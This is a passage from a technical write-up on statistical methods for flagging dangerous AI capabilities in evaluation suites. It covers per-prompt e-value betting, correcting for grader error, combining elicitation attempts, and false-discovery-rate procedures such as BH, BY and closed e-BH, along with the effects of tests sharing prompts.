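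If a model with a population rate of 0.10 had the same correlation, taking two samples on each of 50 prompts and multiplying across all 100 samples would give an expected e-value of about 1.6 million. This number is only a rough guide, since Zhou and colleagues measured one benchmark at a fairly low temperature of 0.3. More randomness in the responses would reduce the correlation, but an evaluator has no good reason to assume it is zero.

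#### Betting on each prompt's average

The fix is to place one bet per prompt. The evaluator averages the scores of all the samples on prompt i to get Ȳᵢ and multiplies the stake by

1 + L(Ȳᵢ − p₀).

For a randomly drawn prompt, the expected value of Ȳᵢ is the population rate, no matter how similar the samples on that prompt are. The expected factor is therefore at most 1 under the null. In the extreme example, Ȳᵢ is 1 for a tenth of prompts and 0 for the rest, so the expected factor is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.778 = 1. In the milder example, Ȳᵢ also averages 0.10, and the expected factor is again 1. The number of samples can differ between prompts, as long as the evaluator chooses it without looking at the results.

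Averaging also allows a larger bet. With one response per prompt, an L of 2.22 is best for a true rate of 0.3. If the evaluator takes ten samples on each prompt and every prompt has a rate of 0.3, most averages fall well above 0.10, so a loss is less likely. The stake then grows by about 41% per prompt with L at 2.22, but doubles with L at 6. If the model always solves some prompts and never solves others, the extra samples add no information and 2.22 is still best. An evaluator who doesn't know which case applies can average the e-values from both bets.

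### When the claim covers only the listed prompts

The naive product is valid under certain conditions for a fixed-list claim, which is about the average success rate on exactly the prompts in the suite. The list is no longer random, so an unusually easy draw of prompts can't mislead the evaluator, because if the list is easy for the model, the claim about that list is true.

Suppose the list has n prompts with success rates r₁ to rₙ, and the evaluator takes m independent samples on each and uses the same L throughout. Write aᵢ = 1 + L(rᵢ − p₀) for the expected factor from one response to prompt i. The expected value of the full product is

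(a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)ᵐ.

By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, the product of n non-negative numbers is at most their average raised to the power n. Here the average of the aᵢ is 1 + L(r̄ − p₀), where r̄ is the model's average success rate on the list. If the null is true, r̄ is at most p₀, so this average is at most 1, and the expected value of the whole product is also at most 1.

*Combining e-values using demi-supermartingales* (2026) covers the more general case of independent non-negative variables whose expected values average at most 1, even if some of those expected values exceed 1. Its bound uses Maclaurin's inequality, which extends the inequality above from the product of all the numbers to products of some of them.

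The argument depends on finishing the list, taking the same number of samples on each prompt and keeping L constant. Suppose a model always solves five of the 50 prompts and never solves the others, so its average is exactly 0.10. With one sample per prompt, the final e-value is 0.003. But if the five easy prompts come first, the e-value after them is 3⁵ = 243, and an evaluator who stops there will wrongly flag the capability. Taking three samples on each easy prompt and one on each of the others always gives a final e-value of 176. Betting on each prompt's average corrects for unequal sample counts, but not for stopping partway through an ordered list.

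An evaluator who wants valid evidence before running every prompt on a list can choose each prompt at random from the whole list. The expected score of every response is then the list's average, whatever the earlier results were. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) add predictions of which questions the model will answer correctly, based on older models' results on the same questions. Bad predictions slow the growth of evidence but don't invalidate it. Hsu and Shekhar also designed rules for choosing informative questions, but found that choosing uniformly at random sometimes worked better.

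The same 500 responses can therefore support one claim much more strongly than the other. Zhou and colleagues found that treating all runs as independent gave confidence intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems, but about twice as wide as necessary for the fixed list. An evaluator who wants to report both claims needs a separate calculation for each.

### When the grader is wrong

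The methods so far assume that every recorded success is real. Suppose instead that a grader passes 5% of failed responses and all successful ones. A model with a true success rate of 0.10 will then have a recorded rate of

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145.

The expected factor of the standard bet rises from 1 to 1 + 2.22 × 0.045 = 1.10. After 50 prompts, the expected e-value is 1.10⁵⁰, or about 117. The exact binomial test with a cutoff of ten successes now flags the capability in 18% of evaluations, up from 2.5%.

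Grader error matters more when the threshold is low. At a threshold of 0.01, where three recorded successes in 50 responses are enough for a flag, this grader will cause a false flag in about 46% of evaluations of a model that never succeeds. Sampling more responses increases that percentage, because the grader's errors push the recorded success rate above 0.01 and a larger sample is more likely to detect the difference.

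A grader that fails correct responses lowers the recorded success rate, so the evaluator may miss a capability the model has but is no more likely to report one it lacks. If the evaluator wants to show that a capability is absent, however, failing correct responses is the more dangerous error because it can lead to a false claim of absence, while passing incorrect responses can only hide a real absence.

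#### How often graders are wrong

Studies from 2026 report very different error rates for automatic graders, and the more common type of error also varies. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared GPT-5-mini's verdicts with human labels on a question-answering benchmark. The model passed 0.46% of the answers humans marked wrong and failed 8.5% of those they marked correct. *Grading the Grader* (2026) tested automatic graders on data-analysis tasks with a single known answer. Every pass in the sample was correct, and the language-model grader recognized 70 of the 72 correct results.

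*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) also reports overly strict graders. Its audit of five benchmarks for AI agents that operate a computer found that 15.3% of the failures it checked were scored wrongly, either because the grader had rejected a valid solution or because the task was broken.

Other graders are too lenient. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges, and 60% to 65% of the errors by the three best judges were wrong answers accepted as correct. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) re-ran the grading code on saved outputs from 97 agent tasks. For each model, between two and nine recorded passes became failures, while only one or two failures became passes.

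The same grader can make different kinds of errors on different tasks. *LazyMem* (2026), which tests long-term memory for AI agents, used human reviewers to check its automatic judge. The judge wrongly passed 16 and wrongly failed 18 of 1,300 answers on one benchmark, but wrongly passed 1 and wrongly failed 293 of 3,768 on another. An overall agreement rate would not show this difference, which determines whether the errors create false flags or conceal real capabilities. A suite that covers many kinds of task therefore needs to check the grader separately on each kind.

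Repeating the grading removes only some of the error. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two language models score responses to 29 questions 50 times each and found that 44.7% of the variation in scores came from the judges' own randomness. Averaging repeated scores reduces this randomness but doesn't correct mistakes that a judge makes every time.

Judges often make the same mistakes, which limits how much adding different judges helps. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that one judge made on a medical benchmark. Three language-model judges repeated the error in 55.8% of their verdicts, compared with the 27.5% expected if errors were independent. Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score on a set of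 safety prompts. Adding more prompts does not reduce that part of the variance.

#### Allowing for grader error

If successes are rare, the simplest solution is for a person to check every recorded pass before it counts. This removes false passes, and responses wrongly marked as failures can only make the test less likely to find the capability present. In a suite of 40 capabilities with 50 responses each, a recorded pass rate of 0.145 means checking about 290 of the 2,000 responses.

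When that is too expensive, the evaluator can raise the threshold. Let f be the share of failures that the grader passes, g the share of successes that it passes, and t the original threshold. The threshold for the recorded success rate becomes

t′ = f + (g − f) × t.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to certify that a model's failure rate is low, but it applies equally to success rates. With f at 0.05, g at 1 and t at 0.10, the formula gives a threshold of 0.145. The evaluator bets 1 + L(Y − 0.145) on each response, or on each prompt's average. For claims that a capability is present, setting g to 1 is always safe because it gives the highest possible threshold, so only f needs estimating.

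Estimating f, the share of failed responses that the grader passes, takes many human labels. If people label 100 failed responses and the grader passed five of them, the estimate is 5%, but a 95% upper bound is 10.2%. Using the upper bound raises the threshold from 0.10 to about 0.19. With 1,000 labeled failures, 50 of which the grader passed, the upper bound is 6.3% and the threshold is about 0.156. The evaluator also has to add the bound's 5% chance of being too low to the test's error rate. Feng and colleagues instead build the uncertainty from the human labels into the test's cutoff. They found that their test was much less sensitive than it would be if the error rates were known exactly.

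The labeled responses must also resemble those in the test. A grader that passes 5% of failures across the suite might pass 20% on one capability, where wrong answers look especially convincing. The correct threshold for that capability would then be 0.28. Changing the grader also requires a new estimate. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) caution in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* that absolute rates from different judges are not interchangeable.

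A third method, prediction-powered inference, corrects the scores directly using a randomly chosen set of human labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* applies it to nine standard tests and requires at least 15 human labels. It also shows that high agreement with humans does not justify skipping the correction. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call "almost perfect". For pass-or-fail scores, higher agreement reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

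The same idea works for e-values. Suppose a person labels each response with probability 1/4. The evaluator starts with the grader's score for every response and adds 4 × (human score − grader's score) to the labeled ones. The corrected score has the right expected value whatever mistakes the grader makes. However, a false pass that a person catches gets a score of 1 − 4 = −3, so L can be at most 1/(0.10 + 3), or about 0.32, to keep the e-value from going negative. Evidence therefore builds up slowly unless people label a large share of the responses.

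All these corrections treat the human labels as correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that labeling mistakes carry over into the grader's estimated error rates. If people miss the same subtle flaws as the grader, f will look smaller than it is. Tests with a mechanical check, such as whether an exploit gives access to a protected file, can avoid much of this problem.

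### Combining elicitation attempts

If each elicitation attempt produces an e-value, the evaluator can merge the e-values into one test per capability. The null hypothesis is then that the success rate is at most 0.10 under every set-up, so a flag means that the rate exceeds 0.10 under at least one set-up.

The average of the e-values is always valid. If each has an expected value of at most 1, so does their average, even if the attempts share prompts or use the same responses. An evaluator can give more weight to a promising set-up if they fix the weights in advance. The average must include every attempt, even those that failed.

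The product of the e-values is valid if they are independent. It is also valid if they are sequential, meaning each has an expected value of at most 1 given the earlier results. An evaluator can therefore study the first attempt, rewrite the instructions and collect new evidence. To multiply e-values for a population claim, the evaluator also has to draw new prompts, because too many easy prompts in the original draw would raise the scores on every attempt. If the prompts are reused, the evaluator has to average the e-values instead. For a fixed-list claim, new responses to the same complete list are enough.

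The choice between the average and the product depends on whether the evaluator expects one set-up to stand out or all of them to work moderately well. Suppose the evaluator collects 50 independent responses from each of five set-ups, with new prompts every time.

| Successes under the five set-ups | Average | Product | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6, 7 and 13 | 29 | 0.0000002 | 146 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 and 10 | 2.5 | 106 | 2.5 |

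In the first row, the average preserves most of the evidence from the one successful set-up, while the product loses all of it. In the second row, only the product reflects the combined evidence from five moderate results. The average is the better default because elicitation is usually a search for the one set-up that works. The evaluator has to choose between them before seeing the results, since picking whichever is larger would be another form of selection.

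Taking the largest e-value is not valid. If the true rate is 0.10 under all five set-ups, the largest of the five e-values has an expected value of about 4.9. With 50 set-ups, the largest reaches 20 in about 15% of evaluations, although a valid e-value would do so at most 5% of the time. Dividing the largest by the number of e-values makes it valid, but the result is never larger than their plain average. More generally, Ramdas and Wang prove that, without assumptions about how the e-values depend on one another, for any valid way of merging them, some fixed weighted average of the e-values and the constant 1 is always at least as large.

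If the e-values are independent, an evaluator can also multiply the e-values within every pair of attempts and average the products, or do the same for every group of three, and so on. *Combining e-values using demi-supermartingales* shows that the largest of all these averages reaches any level x with probability at most 1/x. The reciprocal of the largest average is therefore a valid p-value, although the average itself is not an e-value.

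Randomness can also make a single test more sensitive. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) describes a test that draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and rejects the null at the 5% level if the average e-value is at least 20 × U. Since U is almost always below 1, this test rejects more often than one with a fixed cutoff of 20, and it still keeps the error rate at or below 5%. But two evaluators with identical data can reach different conclusions, so a fixed cutoff is easier to defend for a flag that might delay a model's release.

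## Choosing which capabilities to flag

Once every capability in a suite has a valid p-value or e-value, the evaluator needs a rule to decide which capabilities to flag. Under BH, BY and e-BH, each flag requires less evidence as the number of strong results increases.

### BH, BY and e-BH

BH, used earlier on the biology and cybersecurity tests, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/K, where α is the FDR limit and K is the number of tests. It then flags the k capabilities with the smallest p-values, or none if no k qualifies.

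BY, which Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli published in 2001, follows the same steps as BH but divides every cutoff by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K. For 40 tests this sum is about 4.28, so BY with a limit of 10% is the same as BH with a limit of 2.3%.

To apply e-BH, the evaluator sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th largest e-value is at least K/(αk), and flags the top k capabilities. With 40 capabilities and a limit of 10%, the cutoff is 400/k. Suppose the eight largest e-values are as follows and the other 32 are close to zero.

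| Rank k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-value | 900 | 400 | 150 | 110 | 90 | 70 | 60 | 20 |
| Cutoff 400/k | 400 | 200 | 133 | 100 | 80 | 67 | 57 | 50 |

The seventh e-value is the last to reach its cutoff, so e-BH flags seven capabilities, whether or not the earlier e-values reach theirs. If the third e-value were 120, for example, it would miss its cutoff of 133, but e-BH would still flag all seven. A Bonferroni correction would require an e-value of at least 400 for each capability and would flag only two.

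### Why e-BH limits the false discovery rate

The proof takes three lines. Let R be the number of flags and eᵢ the e-value of capability i.

1. Every flagged capability has eᵢ ≥ K/(αR), so 1/R ≤ αeᵢ/K.
2. Each spurious flag adds 1/R to the FDP, so the FDP is at most the sum of αeᵢ/K over all the capabilities the model lacks.
3. Each of those e-values has an expected value of at most 1, so FDR ≤ α × K₀/K, where K₀ is the number of capabilities the model lacks.

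If the model lacks 32 of the 40 capabilities, the FDR is at most 8%. The proof doesn't require the tests to be independent, because its first two lines hold in every run and the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

Wang and Ramdas show that this bound can't be lowered without further assumptions. In their example, adapted to this suite, all 32 absent capabilities have e-values of 12.5 in the same 8% of runs and zero in the rest, while the eight real capabilities always have e-values of zero. To flag 32 capabilities, e-BH needs each of their e-values to be at least 400/32, or 12.5, so it flags all the absent capabilities in those 8% of runs and nothing in the rest. The FDR is exactly 8%, but every flag e-BH raises is wrong.

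Small errors in the e-values raise the FDR limit only slightly. If the e-values of absent capabilities average up to 1.2 instead of 1, the limit rises from 10% to at most 12%. Large errors make the limit meaningless. The lenient grader described earlier raised the expected e-value to about 117, which puts the limit far above 100%, and the FDR can never exceed 100% anyway.

The same proof does not work for BH because BH's cutoff depends on all the results. At a fixed cutoff c, an absent capability has a p-value of c or less with probability at most c. But some forms of dependence among the results make BH's cutoff tend to fall just above the p-value of an absent capability. E-values avoid this problem because an e-value that reaches a cutoff is at least as large as that cutoff, even if the cutoff depends on the data.

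BH therefore needs an assumption about dependence. Independence is enough, and so is a form of positive dependence called PRDS (positive regression dependence on a subset). To define it, take any set D of possible results such that raising a p-value never moves a result out of D. PRDS requires that, for each absent capability i,

P(the p-values are in D, given pᵢ ≤ u) never falls as u rises.

PRDS roughly requires that a higher p-value for an absent capability not go with lower p-values elsewhere. Under PRDS, BH has the same bound on the false discovery rate as e-BH, α × K₀/K. Without any assumption about dependence between the tests, the proven bound for 40 tests is 4.28 times as high, or 34% instead of 8% when 32 capabilities are absent. BY's stricter cutoffs bring it back to 8%. Tests that share prompts may or may not satisfy PRDS, as the next section explains.

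### What protection against dependence costs

Suppose each of the 40 tests uses 50 independent responses, the null is a success rate of at most 0.10, and the FDR limit is 10%. The table shows how many successes the weakest flagged capability needs, depending on how many capabilities are flagged in total. The e-values come from the likelihood-ratio bet used earlier, which triples the stake after each success. The last column instead converts p-values to e-values with the calibrator e = 0.5/√p.

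| Total flags | BH | BY | e-BH | e-BH with boosting | e-BH on converted p-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 14 | 14 | 13 | 18 |
| 2 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 13 | 17 |
| 4 | 11 | 13 | 13 | 12 | 16 |
| 8 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 12 | 15 |

A difference of one or two successes matters a lot. A capability with a true success rate of 0.20 reaches 11 successes in 42% of runs, 12 in 29%, 13 in 19% and 15 in 6%. If the tests are independent or satisfy PRDS and the evaluator has exact p-values, BH will usually flag more capabilities than BY or e-BH.

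Converting p-values to e-values loses more power than the other options. Because the calibrator has to be valid for every possible p-value, it turns the very small ones that matter here into weaker evidence. For an evaluator who has only p-values and knows nothing about their dependence, BY is usually a better choice than unboosted e-BH on converted p-values.

If the evaluator has only an e-value for each capability, the natural p-value is its reciprocal, 1/e. Running BH on these p-values flags exactly the same capabilities as e-BH, so the e-BH guarantee applies and BY's extra penalty is unnecessary.

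### Boosting

Boosting, shown in the fifth column of the table, recovers some of the evidence that e-BH wastes. In this suite, e-BH compares e-values only with the cutoffs 400, 200, 133 and so on down to 10. An e-value of 190 is worth no more than one of 134, and an e-value below 10 is worth nothing. Wang and Ramdas therefore allow the evaluator to multiply an e-value by a factor b, as long as

E[T(b × e)] ≤ 1 under the null,

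where T rounds down to the nearest cutoff, or to zero if the value is below all of them.

For the likelihood-ratio bet with 50 responses, the rounded e-value averages only 0.29 when the true success rate is 0.10, the worst case under the null. The evaluator can multiply every e-value by 3.93 before rounding, which raises the average to 0.92. A factor of 3.94 would bring ten successes up to the lowest cutoff and raise the average to 1.07, above the limit of 1. With boosting, e-BH needs no more successes than BY in any row of the table, and it still assumes nothing about dependence between tests.

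If the tests satisfy PRDS, the factors only have to meet a weaker condition, so they can be larger. In this example the factor can be 10.5, and e-BH then needs as many successes as BH in all four rows. BH's advantage here therefore comes entirely from the dependence assumption, not from e-BH's use of e-values.

To calculate the boosting factor, the evaluator has to know the e-value's distribution when the null is true. The evaluator can work this out with one response to each of 50 randomly drawn prompts and a reliable grader. With several responses per prompt and a claim about a wider population of prompts, the distribution depends on how much success rates vary between prompts, which the evaluator usually doesn't know. The safe factor is then 1 (no boosting), unless the evaluator can find a factor that works for every distribution the null allows.

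### Randomization, conditional calibration and compound e-values

The evaluator can also use evidence that falls between cutoffs by rounding e-values at random. In the example with seven flags, the eighth e-value is 20 and the cutoff is 50. The evaluator can replace the 20 with 50 with probability 0.4 and with zero otherwise. The expected value is still 20, so the guarantee holds under any dependence, and e-BH now flags the eighth capability 40% of the time. The random draw must be independent of the data, and the evaluator can't repeat it until it gives the result they want.

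The result depends partly on the random draw, a drawback shared with the randomized test for a single capability. In *The stable false discovery rate*, Ramdas (2026) suggests running the analysis many times and reporting a score between 0 and 1 for each capability instead of a list. In each run, every flagged capability receives 1/R, where R is the number of capabilities flagged in that run. The evaluator averages each capability's values over the runs and, if every run produced at least one flag, rescales the averages so that the largest is 1.

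Here, 60% of runs have seven flags and 40% have eight. Each of the first seven capabilities averages 0.6/7 + 0.4/8 = 0.136, and the eighth averages 0.4/8 = 0.05. Dividing by the larger average gives scores of 1 and 0.37. The expected share of the total score that goes to absent capabilities equals the average FDR of the runs. Reporting how often each capability was flagged does not have this guarantee in general.

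Conditional calibration needs much more information. *Bringing closure to FDR control* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2025) describes it as a way to raise e-values when the evaluator knows, under each null in turn, the joint distribution of all K e-values given a suitable summary of the data. The evaluator can then calculate how much of its share of the error limit each capability would use if it were absent, and raise that capability's e-value until it would use the full share. This works under any dependence the evaluator can specify exactly, but in a capability suite the evaluator rarely knows how success on one test relates to success on another.

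*Asymptotic and compound e-values* (Ignatiadis, Wang and Ramdas, 2025) defines compound e-values as non-negative statistics whose expected values under the true nulls sum to at most K. Unlike an ordinary e-value, a single compound e-value can have an expected value above 1 under its null, provided the others are small enough to keep the sum within K. The e-BH proof uses only this bound on the sum, so the FDR is still at most α under any dependence.

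An evaluator can give some capabilities more weight. In a suite with 10 biology tests and 30 others, the evaluator could double the biology e-values and multiply the others by two-thirds, which keeps the total weight equal to the number of tests (10 × 2 + 30 × 2/3 = 40). The evaluator has to set the weights without looking at the test results.

Ignatiadis and colleagues also prove that every procedure that controls the FDR is equivalent to e-BH with some set of compound e-values. If a procedure flags R capabilities, we can assign the value K/(αR) to each flagged capability and zero to the rest. The values of the spurious flags then add up to K × FDP/α, which has an expected value of at most K. Applying e-BH to these values returns the same flags.

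Because averages of compound e-values are also compound e-values, an evaluator can use this result to combine two analyses by averaging, but this can lose a lot of power. Suppose that, with a 10% limit on the false discovery rate, one analysis of the 40 tests flags five capabilities and another flags the same five plus three more. Each flagged capability has an e-value of 80 in the first analysis and 50 in the second, and unflagged capabilities have 0. The five shared flags average 65, which is below the 80 needed to flag five capabilities, and the other three average 25, which is below the 50 needed to flag eight. The combined analysis therefore flags nothing, even though both analyses flagged the same five.

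### Closed e-BH

Closed e-BH, which Xu, Fischer and Ramdas introduced in April 2025, always flags at least as many capabilities as e-BH and needs no extra information. It considers every group of capabilities that the model might lack. For a proposed list of flags and each possible group A, the evaluator works out what the FDP would be if the model lacked exactly the capabilities in A. The list passes if, for every group,

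average e-value in A ≥ (FDP if A is the absent group) / α.

The evaluator then flags the largest list that passes. One of the groups is the true set of absent capabilities, so the actual FDP is at most α times the average e-value in that group. This average has an expected value of at most 1 however the e-values depend on one another, so the FDR is at most α.

Suppose two capabilities have e-values of 16 and 6, and the limit is 10%. The e-BH procedure flags neither, because one e-value would have to reach 20 or both would have to reach 10. To decide whether to flag both, closed e-BH checks three groups.

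| Capabilities the model might lack | FDP if both are flagged | Average e-value needed | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1/2 | 5 | 16 |
| Second only | 1/2 | 5 | 6 |
| Both | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The list passes all three checks, so closed e-BH flags both capabilities. The second e-value is large enough because, if the first capability is real and the second is not, only half the flags are false.

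Every list that e-BH produces also passes these checks. If each of the R flagged capabilities has an e-value of at least K/(αR), and a group A contains r of them, the e-values in A add up to at least rK/(αR). The group has at most K members, so its average e-value is at least r/(αR), as the check requires.

Xu, Fischer and Ramdas give an example with three e-values, 60, 39 and 11, and a limit of 5%. They state that e-BH flags only one, but it flags two, because 39 is above the cutoff of 30 for two flags. Closed e-BH flags all three.

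In the 40-capability example, the eighth capability has an e-value of 20 but needs 50 to be flagged under e-BH. If the 32 lower e-values are all zero, closed e-BH reduces the threshold to 41.25, which is still too high. But if they are all 0.7, closed e-BH flags the eighth capability. The hardest check assumes that the model lacks this capability and the 32 below it, and the 0.7s raise the group's average e-value enough to pass. A bet that drives e-values close to zero after ordinary failures can therefore prevent other capabilities from being flagged. Checking every group separately would take about a trillion comparisons for 40 tests, but only the smallest e-values inside and outside the list of flagged capabilities matter, so at most tens of thousands of comparisons are needed.

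*Admissibility and Complete Classes for False Discovery Rate Control with E-values* (Sun and Wang, 2026) compared the two procedures in simulations with a 5% FDR limit. With 200 tests and 20 real effects, e-BH found 15.8% of the real effects and closed e-BH found 17.9%. With 5,000 tests and 1,500 real effects, e-BH found 42.8% and closed e-BH found 53.2%. The gain was larger when a larger share of the effects was real, so it may be small in a suite that tests for dangerous capabilities the model mostly lacks. Both procedures were also very conservative, with actual FDRs below 0.5% in the simulations with 200 tests.

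#### Choosing a list after seeing the results

Several lists can pass the checks, and *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (Xu, Solari and colleagues, 2025) proves that the evaluator can choose among them after seeing the results. In the two-capability example, a list with only the first capability also passes, but a list with only the second does not. An evaluator who is uncomfortable flagging the second capability, whose e-value of 6 would be too weak in a single test at the 10% level, can therefore drop it.

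The evaluator can also switch from FDR to FWER control after seeing the results, using the same e-values. FWER control requires every group that contains a flagged capability to have an average e-value of at least 1/α, which is 10 here. In the 40-capability example, with the other 32 e-values close to zero, only the two capabilities with the largest e-values meet this requirement. The evaluator could therefore report seven flags under an FDR limit of 10%, or only those two under an FWER limit of 10%.

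Some subsets of a list of flagged capabilities lose the list's guarantee on false discoveries. For example, a biology team that reads only the flags with e-values of 70 and 60 has no such guarantee, because those two e-values are too low to qualify as a separate list.

### Closed versions of BH and BY

*A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (Goeman, June 2026) applies the same idea to BH. When the model has 8 of 40 capabilities, BH with a limit of 10% keeps the FDR at or below 8%, so some of the permitted error goes unused. Older "adaptive" methods estimate the share of absent capabilities and relax the cutoffs to match. Because that estimate can exceed 1, they sometimes flag fewer capabilities than BH. None has a proof of FDR control under PRDS.

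Closed BH relaxes the cutoffs for larger p-values when other p-values are much smaller than BH requires. It never flags fewer capabilities than BH, and it is valid under PRDS or under a weaker condition on a single expected value. Suppose two tests have p-values of 0.04 and 0.15, and the limit is 10%. BH flags only the first because the second is above 0.10. Closed BH flags both because the smaller p-value is at most 0.05 and the larger is at most 0.20. As with closed e-BH, a weak result can be flagged because another result is strong. A p-value of 0.15 is poor evidence by itself, so experts should see the individual p-values along with the flags.

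Closed BY reduces the penalty that BY pays for allowing any dependence. BY's penalty depends on the total number of tests, while closed BY uses a smaller penalty when it checks a smaller group. Xu and colleagues and Goeman ran their procedures on the same datasets, with these numbers of discoveries at a limit of 10%:

| Data | Tests | BY | Closed BY | BH | Closed BH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-attack treatment trial | 15 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
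| School assessment | 34 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
| Software example | 50 | 17 | 20 | 21 | 22 |
| Leukemia gene expression | 7,128 | 743 | 799 | 1,605 | 1,688 |

For the two datasets closest in size to a 40-capability suite, closed BY makes up most of the difference in the number of discoveries between BY and BH. These counts do not show which discoveries are correct, so the argument for the closed procedures depends on their proofs.

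### Which procedures cannot be improved

A procedure is admissible if no other procedure with the same FDR guarantee always flags at least the same capabilities and sometimes more. BH, BY and e-BH are all inadmissible because their closed versions improve on them.

Sun and Wang proved in September 2026 that closed e-BH is admissible, meaning it cannot be improved, at any FDR limit if it reports every list that passes. If it reports a single list that can't be extended, it is admissible exactly when the limit is below 50%, which covers any sensible choice. They also showed that for every e-value procedure with a guarantee under arbitrary dependence, some admissible version of closed e-BH, possibly one that uses weighted averages, does at least as well.

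These results don't determine which admissible version to use. With three or more tests and any ordinary FDR limit, no procedure that treats all capabilities alike always flags at least as many as every other such procedure. The theorems also apply only when the e-values may depend on one another in any way. If the e-values are independent, the evaluator can multiply them within each group instead of averaging them. For example, independent e-values of 6 and 5 multiply to 30, so this version flags both capabilities at a 10% limit, although their average of 5.5 would be too low.

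Closed BY is not admissible, but the improvement Sun and Wang found applies only when one p-value is slightly above α and all the others are tiny. With 40 tests and a limit of 10%, the other 39 p-values would all have to be below 0.0006, so the improvement hardly matters in practice.

#### Weights from a pilot study

Weighted averages are useful when the evaluator has earlier evidence that isn't reliable enough to count as part of the test. Give each capability a positive score sᵢ, with higher scores for those that look more likely to be present. When checking a group A, the evaluator gives capability i the weight

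sᵢ / (sum of the scores in A).

A more cautious version first gives every capability in the group a weight of 1/K, then divides the remaining weight according to the scores. This guarantees that at least one list that passes the checks includes every capability e-BH would flag.

In Sun and Wang's simulation with 200 tests and 20 real effects, ordinary closed e-BH found 17.9% of the real effects. Weights based on accurate pilot data raised this to 47.1% with the simple version and 24.8% with the cautious version. Adding the pilot data directly to the test raised it to 53.7%. But when the pilot data contained a lasting measurement error, adding them directly raised the FDR to 7.1%, above the limit of 5%. With weights based on the same faulty data, the FDR stayed below 0.5%, although the simple weights found slightly fewer effects than no weights.

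For a capability suite, the pilot could be an early round of prompts scored by a cheap, unchecked grader. Inaccurate scores would mean flagging fewer capabilities, but they would not invalidate the false-discovery guarantee as long as the pilot results are independent of the e-values in the final test.

### Matching the procedure to the suite

The choice depends mostly on what the evaluator knows about dependence between tests.

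| Procedure | Valid under arbitrary dependence? | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| BH | No | Valid p-values, with independence or PRDS |
| Closed BH | No | Valid p-values, with PRDS or Goeman's weaker condition |
| BY and closed BY | Yes | Valid p-values |
| e-BH and closed e-BH | Yes | Valid e-values |
| e-BH with boosting | Yes, unless the factor assumes PRDS | A factor proven safe under the null |
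| e-BH with randomization | Yes | Random draws independent of the data |
| e-BH with compound e-values | Yes | Expected values that total at most K over the true nulls |
| e-BH with conditional calibration | Only if the dependence is known | The joint distribution under each null |
| Closed e-BH with products | No | Independent e-values |

If each capability has its own prompts and responses, and the evaluator collects a fixed number of responses, closed BH on exact p-values is a good choice. If tests share prompts or responses in ways the evaluator can't model, closed e-BH is safer, and closed BY is a reasonable alternative when only p-values are available. These recommendations apply when the evaluator fixes the list of tests in advance; a later section covers capabilities proposed during the evaluation.

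The evaluator also has to choose the procedure before seeing the results, because none of these guarantees covers running several procedures and reporting the longest list of flagged capabilities.

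## Whether the guarantee survives when tests share prompts

Good prompts take experts a long time to write, so evaluators reuse them. A suite may use the same 50 laboratory scenarios to test several capabilities, or give the same 50 tasks to every model. This can make the p-values correlated, and BH's guarantee may not hold. Whether it holds depends on what the tests share besides the wording of the prompts, and on whether the claims cover only the listed prompts or a wider population of prompts.

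### What the tests have in common

Suppose an evaluator uses one list of 50 scenarios to test whether a model can plan a chemical synthesis and whether it can troubleshoot one, and draws separate responses for each test. Under a fixed-list claim, the two tests are independent because random variation in one set of responses doesn't affect the other. A hard scenario may lower both success rates, but it does so by changing the true rates the claims describe, not by linking the errors in the two estimates. BH therefore controls the false discovery rate at its stated level.

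The tests lose this independence if they share something else that is random. For example, an evaluator might use a single set of human labels to estimate how often the grader passes failed responses, then raise every test's threshold to allow for it. If the estimate is too low, every test will be too lenient.

Grading one response for several capabilities also creates dependence, even on a fixed list. The dependence is often positive, because a long and careful response may pass several tests, but it is negative if the capabilities compete. For example, if two tests cover different ways of breaking into a server and each response tries only one, a response that passes one test must fail the other.

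For a population claim, the draw of prompts is random. If the draw contains unusually many easy prompts, the model will look better on every test that uses them, even with fresh responses for each test. This usually makes the tests positively dependent, but some pairs can be negatively dependent, since a draw with many chemistry tasks and few programming tasks will raise one score and lower the other. When several models answer the same prompts and the evaluator tests each model against a fixed threshold, fresh responses make the tests independent under a fixed-list claim, but the tests still tend to be positively dependent under a population claim because the same prompts are often hard for different models.

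Comparing models with each other creates another dependence between the tests. If 20 models are each tested against one baseline, all 20 tests use the baseline's responses, so a baseline that scores low by chance makes every other model look better. When all pairs are compared, a model that scores high by chance looks better against every rival, but tests between other models are unaffected.

| What the tests share | Fixed-list claim | Population claim |
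|---|---|---|
| Prompts, with fresh responses for each capability | Independent, so BH holds | Usually positive dependence, so BH plausibly holds |
| Responses, each graded for several capabilities | BH plausibly holds unless capabilities compete | Same |
| Prompts, with several models tested against a threshold | Independent, so BH holds | Usually positive dependence, so BH plausibly holds |
| One baseline that many models try to beat | BH holds approximately for one-sided tests | BH plausibly holds for one-sided tests |
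| Models, compared in all pairs | No proof for BH | No proof for BH |

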